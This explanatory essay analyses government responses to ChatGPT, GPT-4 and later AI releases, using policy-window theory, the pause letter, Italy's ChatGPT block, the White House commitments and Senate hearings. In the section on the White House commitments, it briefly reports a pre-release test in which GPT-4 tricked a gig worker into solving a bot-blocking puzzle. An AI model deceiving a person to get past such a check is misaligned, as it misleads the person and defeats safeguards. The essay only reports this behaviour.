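# How Governments Reacted to Surprising AI Advances, 2023–2025

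## What does it mean for an AI release to open a policy window?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot. Within a year, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, the British government had hosted an international summit on the safety of the most capable models, and legislators in Brussels and Washington were arguing over rules for a kind of system that most of their voters had never tried before that winter. Governments reacted strongly to some later releases and barely at all to others, and the strength of their reactions did not match what specialists thought of the technology.

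A policy window is a short period in which a problem has officials' attention and they can adopt a proposal that somebody has already prepared. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how the US federal government chooses what to work on. A surprise window is a policy window opened by an AI release that the public or officials did not expect.

### The releases

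| Date | Release | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy blocks the service for about four weeks in spring 2023; the EU and China write rules that cover such systems |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Open letter calling for a pause (March); US Senate hearing (May); statement on extinction risk (May); US executive order (October); Bletchley summit in Britain (November) |
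| 12 September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), in a preview version | Little visible reaction from governments |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI), announced but not yet released | Much discussion among specialists, little among officials |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek, a Chinese company) | Sharp fall in US technology shares; new dispute over US controls on chip exports to China; bans on the app on official devices in several countries |

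The right-hand column lists what followed each release, but the release may not have caused all of it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also released only fifteen weeks apart, so it is hard to attribute the reactions of 2023 to one or the other.

Developers train a language model by running huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For years, the surest way to make a model more capable was to use more training compute. Regulators like the measure because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the finished model. Some laws therefore contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

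The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. During training, the developer rewards chains that end in a correct solution, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result. These models tend to do better the longer they work on a question, so part of their ability comes from computation during use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

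### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one are separate activities that can happen in any order. In the textbook picture of government, they happen in sequence: an official notices the problem, civil servants work out the options, and the official picks the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, lay out Kingdon's alternative, in which policy emerges from three "streams".

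The problem stream contains far more conditions than officials can take seriously. A worsening statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden event may draw their attention to one of them. The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, agencies and interest groups draft and revise over years, often with some other problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, lobbying and what officials take to be the national mood, and it determines whether anybody in power wants to act.

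A window opens when the three streams come together, and somebody usually has to join them. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, lobbyists or experts who put time and reputation into a favoured proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon, as quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government" with their solutions at hand.

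On this account, most windows close unused because attention moves on faster than anyone can write a workable proposal from scratch. When policy does change, the people who get the change they wanted are those who already had a draft. Their draft must also look technically feasible, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of acceptance by voters and elected officials. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep their attention on a problem only once they know that a solution exists. To understand the policies of 2023, we should therefore look at which proposals had already been drafted by November 2022.

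Kingdon wrote mainly about how issues reach the agenda, but many get no further. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later attempts to fill this gap in his theory. The most useful one here, by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, splits the policy window in two. A problem and a proposal are joined in an "agenda window", and the proposal must then get past vetoes and party divisions and win enough votes in a later "decision window". The model can therefore account for a legislature that holds many hearings and passes nothing.

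DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that scholars who apply the framework often fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently. A sympathetic analyst can describe nearly any successful policy, after the fact, as three streams meeting. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that a particular event mattered.

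### Sudden events and fading attention

Kingdon also coined the phrase "focusing event" for a crisis or symbol that pushes a problem into view, but he used it loosely. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined it more strictly in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives his full definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will draw.

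Many focusing events draw attention but do not change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the political agenda but seldom produce new law. Much depends on which groups are already organised. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after an event, so defenders of existing policy are also active during the window. DeLeo and colleagues limit the opportunity to the fairly short period when the press and public are watching the disaster and the recovery.

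In *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public attention to most domestic "crises" rises and fades in a cycle that isn't driven by changes in real conditions. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is very confident it can be fixed. People next realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue settles into low, occasional concern. Downs said little about whose proposals win, but his cycle suggests that proposals have a better chance if they hide their costs or reach a vote before anyone has counted those costs.

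Downs relied on his own impressions, whereas Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, abolished or replaced one of its own organisations. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Organisations founded during a surge of interest could continue unchanged or close, but typically a successor with a similar task replaced them. Applying these findings to AI requires caution because, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledge, reorganising government does not prove that policy has changed, and because they measured activity by decade, whereas the AI releases came months apart.

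The idea that a short burst of activity can have lasting effects is central to the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who borrowed the name "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue that because a government can't attend to everything at once, it leaves most subjects to small communities of specialists, who adjust policy slightly from year to year. When a single interest dominates such a community, they call it a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on an institution in charge and a favourable public image of the subject, and it reduces pressure for change.

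Occasionally an issue's public image changes, and outsiders begin to feel entitled to a say. The issue then moves up to the president and the whole Congress, and each step makes the next one easier. American civilian nuclear power kept its policy monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise, and began to lose it once opponents had made danger the main association. Federal crime policy followed this pattern in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, worry and hearings then stopped moving together.

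The winners in this account are newcomers who have managed to redefine the subject, rather than Kingdon's patient drafters, though the same people can be both. Attention is as brief as in Downs's account, but the institutions that newcomers build while they have it can hold a new balance in place long after the public has lost interest. Baumgartner and colleagues add that reaching the top of the agenda does not guarantee a reform's success, since opponents often weaken it at the point of decision.

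### Disasters and product launches

Birkland developed his theory from physical cases. *After Disaster* covers four types of event, which are earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A chatbot launch is an odd addition to that list because it shows what a machine can do and may have harmed nobody on the day of the launch.

An AI release can qualify as a focusing event because the definition includes events that reveal the possibility of future harm, but somebody then has to argue what that harm is. After an oil spill, people dispute the cause and who is to blame, but everyone can see the oil on the beach. A person who had just tried ChatGPT could take it as a warning about school essays, office jobs, false news or human extinction, or as a business opportunity. Signé, summarising Birkland, lists clarity about causes and harms among the conditions that help an event open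 a policy window. By that standard, an AI release should be a weak focusing event, and it should leave unusual room for people to use it in support of very different proposals.

The possible harm from AI is also not confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues argued that even the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, partly because it had no geographical boundary and partly because experts had expected something like it. Both objections apply to AI. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) nonetheless treats generative AI, the family of systems that produce text or images, as a focusing event. That seems reasonable as long as the term refers to sudden public attention and does not imply a disaster.

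The same release can surprise some groups more than others. ChatGPT astonished the public more than it did researchers, who had been able to use related OpenAI models since 2020. With o1 and o3, the reverse was closer to the truth. Specialists follow test scores, an example of what Kingdon called indicators, while most people, including most legislators, notice products. DeLeo and colleagues don't draw a sharp line between indicators and events, since indicators that accumulate quickly enough can affect the agenda much as an event does. They also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that windows tend to open through accumulated experience rather than single events, which is a reason to be wary of attributing what happened after GPT-4 to ChatGPT alone.

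Unlike an oil spill, an AI launch happens on a date the company chooses. The company also knows more about the product than any official does and has an interest in the rules that follow. According to Signé's summary, Khanal and colleagues even call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs".

AI policy had more ordinary focusing events before 2022. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, point to incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance that had already shifted policy, including the pushback against an algorithm in Britain's visa system. They also warned that a window was closing, but they used the term for a slower process than Kingdon did, in which the ideas and interests of a young field harden. Such incidents received little attention in US federal AI strategy documents. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*,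 analysed 63 of these documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that the events and indicators they mentioned were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical. The documents often raised ethical concerns in general terms but much less often proposed specific measures to address them, and most concrete recommendations gave the work to experts in industry or government. This resembles a loose and recent policy monopoly. By the time ChatGPT was released, the field already had specialists, policy drafts and an established way of discussing AI.

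### What to ask of each case

The first question is whether surprise caused the policy. A release might lead a government to act when it otherwise wouldn't have, bring forward a measure it already planned, or change what the measure contains. Each effect requires different evidence. If a proposal is older than the release, the release may explain its timing, and perhaps its adoption, but not the original idea. It is probably impossible to be certain about the cause. Even with decades of hindsight, Baumgartner and colleagues could not say whether the press, the public or Congress had moved first on the crime legislation of 1968.

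The next question is whether the policy lasted. Peters and Hogwood's categories of outcome (carried on, closed, or replaced by a successor) fit the new AI bodies of 2023 well. Whether a policy lasts depends as much on its legal form as on attention. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and no law enforces a company's voluntary promise to a government, but a statute stays in force until a legislature votes to change it.

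A policy is calibrated to a problem if its target, strength, timing and ease of revision fit the evidence available to officials when they made it. A rule does not fail this test merely because the technology later took an unexpected turn, although it might if it was hard to revise. Political scientists' theories of government over- and under-reaction bear on this question. The number of new measures does not show whether they were well calibrated. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing institutions and programmes, without a close look at whether those had worked.

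## What were the first responses to ChatGPT and GPT-4?

The first organised response to GPT-4 came from outside government. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the model. Over the next six months, an Italian regulator's order led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, and the White House collected safety promises from fifteen companies. These responses came quickly partly because none of them required a vote in a legislature.

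### The pause letter

The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered every important developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. Other AI research and sales of existing models could continue.

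A less famous paragraph lists what FLI wanted from governments, including dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These were prepared proposals in Kingdon's sense, and an official could adopt any of them without stopping a training run.

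The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the central term in its open letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to complaints that nobody knew what the phrase meant by saying that a pause could apply above a compute threshold, but it gave no number. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not have known where the threshold was.

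The letter's best-known signatories were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Some early names were false. According to FLI, somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people then maliciously added other people's names.

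Signing the letter that called for a six-month pause did not necessarily mean supporting one. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) is a student paper that has not been peer reviewed. It draws on 37 contributions from 143 people contacted by email, mostly early signatories. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause.

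Competition was the obvious obstacle to a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought companies did not trust their rivals to stop too. FLI hoped a joint public commitment would solve this problem, but it had no way to bring one about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He did not agree to a pause, but said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time".

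The fallback, a government moratorium, also had weaknesses. FLI named no statute under which a government could order one. Eric Schmidt objected that a pause would simply benefit China (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That is plausible if the pause ends on time, but FLI had asked for "at least" six months and acknowledged that the governance work would take longer.

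### Two kinds of critic

Researchers who study the present harms of AI thought the letter drew attention to the wrong problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply (DAIR, 2023) by researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that FLI had cited in the letter's first footnote. The reply agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and ignored exploited workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. It called for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products generate.

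Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they described a more immediate one. For example, they worried less about the floods of propaganda that FLI feared than about careless reliance on chatbots. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it drafted with an automated tool. They also thought FLI had borrowed its containment approach from nuclear weapons, and that it would not work for AI because language models were far cheaper to build and getting cheaper. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules that differed by application.

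Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about containment is stronger against permanent controls than against a short pause. Nobody could withdraw LLaMA from circulation, but the Future of Life Institute wanted to delay the next, larger models, which few companies could then afford to train. Their argument that a pause would do nothing for people already harmed by existing products was stronger.

Sceptics of the risk itself opposed the proposed six-month pause for different reasons. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) summarised the case against it that he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made in an online discussion. They considered the proposal's premises sensationalist. They also argued that a pause would slow valuable products, and that six months would make little difference to a decades-long path towards human-level AI. Ng thought that only governments could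 enforce a pause, and that their intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation.

Both groups accused FLI of hype, but DAIR wanted immediate regulation and Ng wanted people to feel more optimistic about the technology, so they were unlikely to unite behind a counter-proposal.

By September the pause had failed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) nevertheless credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, which is close to what the student survey's respondents had hoped for. FLI's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) went further, claiming that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk and listing congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger EU draft law among the events since. The letter did not necessarily cause these events, and ChatGPT's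 popularity would probably have prompted some of them anyway. UNESCO's response is better evidence of the letter's influence because, according to FLI, UNESCO used the letter to press member states on its existing AI ethics principles. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the same press release of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

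### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, could act against OpenAI under an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This 2016 EU privacy law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

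The main objection from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in the notice printed by VareseNews (2023), was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The GDPR requires companies to have a recognised ground, such as consent, for using personal data. OpenAI had also not told people that it was collecting their data. The later *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), in which the Garante recounts the case, adds that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. ChatGPT also had no age filter, although OpenAI said the service was for users over 13.

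Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to restrict its use of data, and OpenAI complied by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

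Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI to meet seven of its conditions by 30 April 2023. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to Italian users before they signed up. It had to let people in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its purposes against people's rights. It also had to ask users their age. The remaining conditions were to run a public information campaign by 15 May and to submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May, with verification starting no later than 30 September.

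ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find. It also gave people across the EU, not just in Italy, a new form to refuse the use of their data in training.

A much weaker chatbot with the same data practices would have broken the same rules the Garante cited, which were already years old. ChatGPT's sudden popularity probably explains why a breach at ChatGPT made the news and came to a regulator's attention within days. The surprise thus affected which company the Garante investigated and when.

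The Garante did not penalise OpenAI until November 2024, when it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had breached its duties on legal basis, transparency and age checks. It also said that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it and had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023. OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision.

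The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because it held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU base in one member state answers chiefly to that state's regulator for cross-border matters. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The court rejected the Garante's argument that it was still responsible for violations completed before that date.

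Legal scholars have criticised this reasoning. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the court's view of jurisdiction is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT launched. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that no other European authority had issued a final decision on that period, although authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states had opened investigations in 2023. It nonetheless argues that the 2023 block was effective, because it made OpenAI change its product within weeks. The Garante could still appeal when the paper was written.

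### A sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman testified at a US Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google (Goudarzi, 2023). According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement.

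The organisers deliberately left policy out of the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* similarly argued that a simple claim could attract a broad coalition and keep the discussion on topic. Executives also risked very little by signing. Altman signed the statement, which contained no technical detail, even though he had found the pause letter lacking in it.

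Critics suspected the companies' motives. Dylan Baker of DAIR called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A company may well benefit if the public thinks its product is very powerful and regulators overlook the harm it already does. The charge is less convincing against Hinton, who no longer worked for a company with such a product.

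Officials responded quickly to the one-sentence statement. Within days Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that his government was looking at the risk very carefully, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. But Sunak was already familiar with the subject, having discussed existential risk with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic a week before the statement appeared. The statement gave politicians an expert endorsement they could quote in support of whatever policy they already had in mind.

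### The White House commitments

The US administration dealt with the companies directly. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House and told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. After negotiations, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on 21 July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

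| What the companies promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Whether a company published results, but seldom how thorough the tests were |
| Share information about risks with governments and one another | Membership of a joint body, but little of what passed through it |
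| Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | Almost nothing without access to the company |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Whether a reporting scheme or reward existed |
| Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images | Whether a product carried the mark and how easily it came off |
| Publish each major model's abilities, limits and suitable uses | Whether a report appeared and what it covered |
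| Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks | That some research existed, but not its priority |
| Use advanced AI to address problems such as disease and climate change | Very little, since almost any useful project would count |

Where the July commitments referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models then available. These clauses therefore did not apply to the models that had caused the alarm. FLI had proposed a similar threshold in March, but for a halt rather than for testing and disclosure. The commitment to mark AI-generated content covered sound and images, but not text, which was what ChatGPT produced.

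Some of the promises covered things companies already did. OpenAI had already published a "system card" for GPT-4 that reported on risky behaviour in tests, including a case in which the model tricked a gig worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. For a company that already published such reports, promising to do so mainly made it more awkward to stop. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

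Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on it. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

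A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. The scores probably understate compliance on security, because a company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. They may overstate it elsewhere, because a published policy can earn credit even if staff don't follow it. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet such promises. The White House had not required such disclosure in 2023.

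### Speed, legal force and precision

| Response | Time after GPT-4's release | Legal force | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 8 days | None | Exact about duration, vague about which models |
| Italian order | 16 days | Binding under the GDPR | Nine conditions, most with deadlines in April or May |
| Extinction statement | 11 weeks | None | No action named |
| White House commitments | 18 weeks for the first seven companies | None | Eight topics, few measurable standards |

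The Italian order was the only binding response, yet it came nearly as fast as an open letter. The Garante could act this quickly because legislators had settled the difficult questions years earlier, when they wrote the GDPR. For the same reason, it could act only on problems those legislators had foreseen. It could not have suspended ChatGPT over the danger of the next model or the risk of extinction.

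Companies were more willing to support voluntary proposals that demanded less of them. FLI asked for an expensive halt, and none of the leading developers agreed. The Center for AI Safety asked for no action, and their chief executives signed its statement. The White House asked for measures that some companies had already begun, and fifteen companies accepted within two months. This fits Downs's account, in which proposals fare best before people recognize the sacrifices involved. OpenAI did accept demanding terms in Italy, but refusing them would have kept ChatGPT out of the country.

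## Why did Congress hold so many hearings and pass no general AI law?

In 2023 and 2024, one US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, and the Senate majority leader hosted nine private forums on AI. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. A committee chair can call a hearing almost at will, but both chambers must pass the same text of a law, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Senators from both parties said early on that they wanted to regulate AI, but they did not agree on which harm to regulate, and their leaders did not choose one.

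### Three proposals at one hearing

At a hearing on 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

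| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers regulation | A model's capabilities or, as a simpler substitute, its training compute | Release to a very large public, such as 100 million people | Use in a high-risk setting, such as an election |
| Main duty | Obtain a licence, pass safety tests and accept independent audits | Convince outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms, as drug makers must | Assess the system's impact, test it for bias and tell people they are dealing with AI |
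| Who enforces it | A new agency that can withdraw the licence | A new cabinet-level body that can recall products, and perhaps an international one | Existing agencies |

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models much more powerful than current ones. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested licensing models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open-source developers.

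Marcus was more worried about products already on sale. He had signed the pause letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and he would rather delay mass release than delay research. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses, not for the technology itself. She told Senator Lindsey Graham she did not think the country needed a new agency, but later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one.

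These plans would have addressed different problems. A licence requirement for very capable models would not cover a weak chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and a rule about medical or electoral use would not stop a company from building a model that could help someone make a weapon. Congress could have combined the approaches, but it would then have had to agree on several new legal duties at once.

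### The lesson of social media

Nearly every senator who spoke compared AI with social media. In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said the government had chosen to stay out of a new industry's way and that he disliked the results. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to seize that moment" and must not fail again.

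The comparison gave senators a reason to act quickly, but they proposed different remedies. Graham, thinking of parents who could not sue a platform after a child's suicide, wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Hawley expected companies to end up controlling any agency that regulated them, and asked why Congress did not simply let injured people sue. Marsha Blackburn wanted a national privacy law and payment for musicians whose songs companies used in training.

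Altman objected that ChatGPT "is not social media", because people use it to produce something that then spreads by other means. Marcus similarly distinguished generating content from reproducing it. If they were right, Section 230 might not protect AI companies, and some of the remedies senators had in mind were suited to social media instead.

Several senators also brought old proposals. Peter Welch planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital regulator he had sponsored the year before. Amy Klobuchar promoted one bill that would let news publishers bargain jointly with technology platforms and another that would open platforms' data to researchers. This behaviour fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which advocates attach existing proposals to new problems. However, most of these drafts dealt with problems older than ChatGPT, and none was a general AI law that other senators could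 unite behind.

### What senators came to believe

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the subcommittee's six hearings, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then labeled passages of one to six lines by theme and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up.

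In Leach's view, three prominent beliefs drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing and made stronger regulation look unrealistic or even unpatriotic. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman had said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the second hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Witnesses and senators also treated the technology's spread as inevitable. Booker and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, both said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. The third belief, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies were building technology that served American values, so rules should not slow them down.

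The quotations show senators repeating the industry's language, but senators may have held such views before any executive testified. Leach coded the transcripts alone and did not compare them with hearings that led to a law. The claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is also doubtful. In the main text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes only eight as solely industry. Leach also presents Blumenthal as unwilling to consider limits on the companies' power, yet Blumenthal co-wrote the toughest licensing plan in the Senate.

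### The licensing plan and the closed forums

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their bipartisan AI framework on 8 September 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts as licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies developing sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The plan would also use export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from hostile countries. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that the new body could carry out audits, that people could sue over harms such as breaches of privacy, and that Section 230 would not cover AI.

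The two senators' framework thus combined Altman's proposal for licences, Montgomery's for rules on high-risk uses and Hawley's for lawsuits. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but the senators did not turn the whole plan into a bill before that Congress ended. In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass a short bill that dealt only with Section 230 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

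Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had meanwhile started a separate process. He thought ordinary hearings, built around senators' questions, did not suit such a complex subject. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators "just listen", as VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* quotes him. With the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, he held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests.

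More than 60 senators came to the first forum to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported beforehand that only the four organisers would be able to question the speakers. Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren and other senators objected to the format. The guest lists varied by subject, and the one for national security was especially lopsided. Its 21 participants included two civil-society groups and one labour union, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

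After the first forum, Schumer said the participants agreed that government should play a role in regulating AI. This was little progress, since Altman, Marcus and Montgomery had already agreed on this in May. By December, Schumer was calling comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious".

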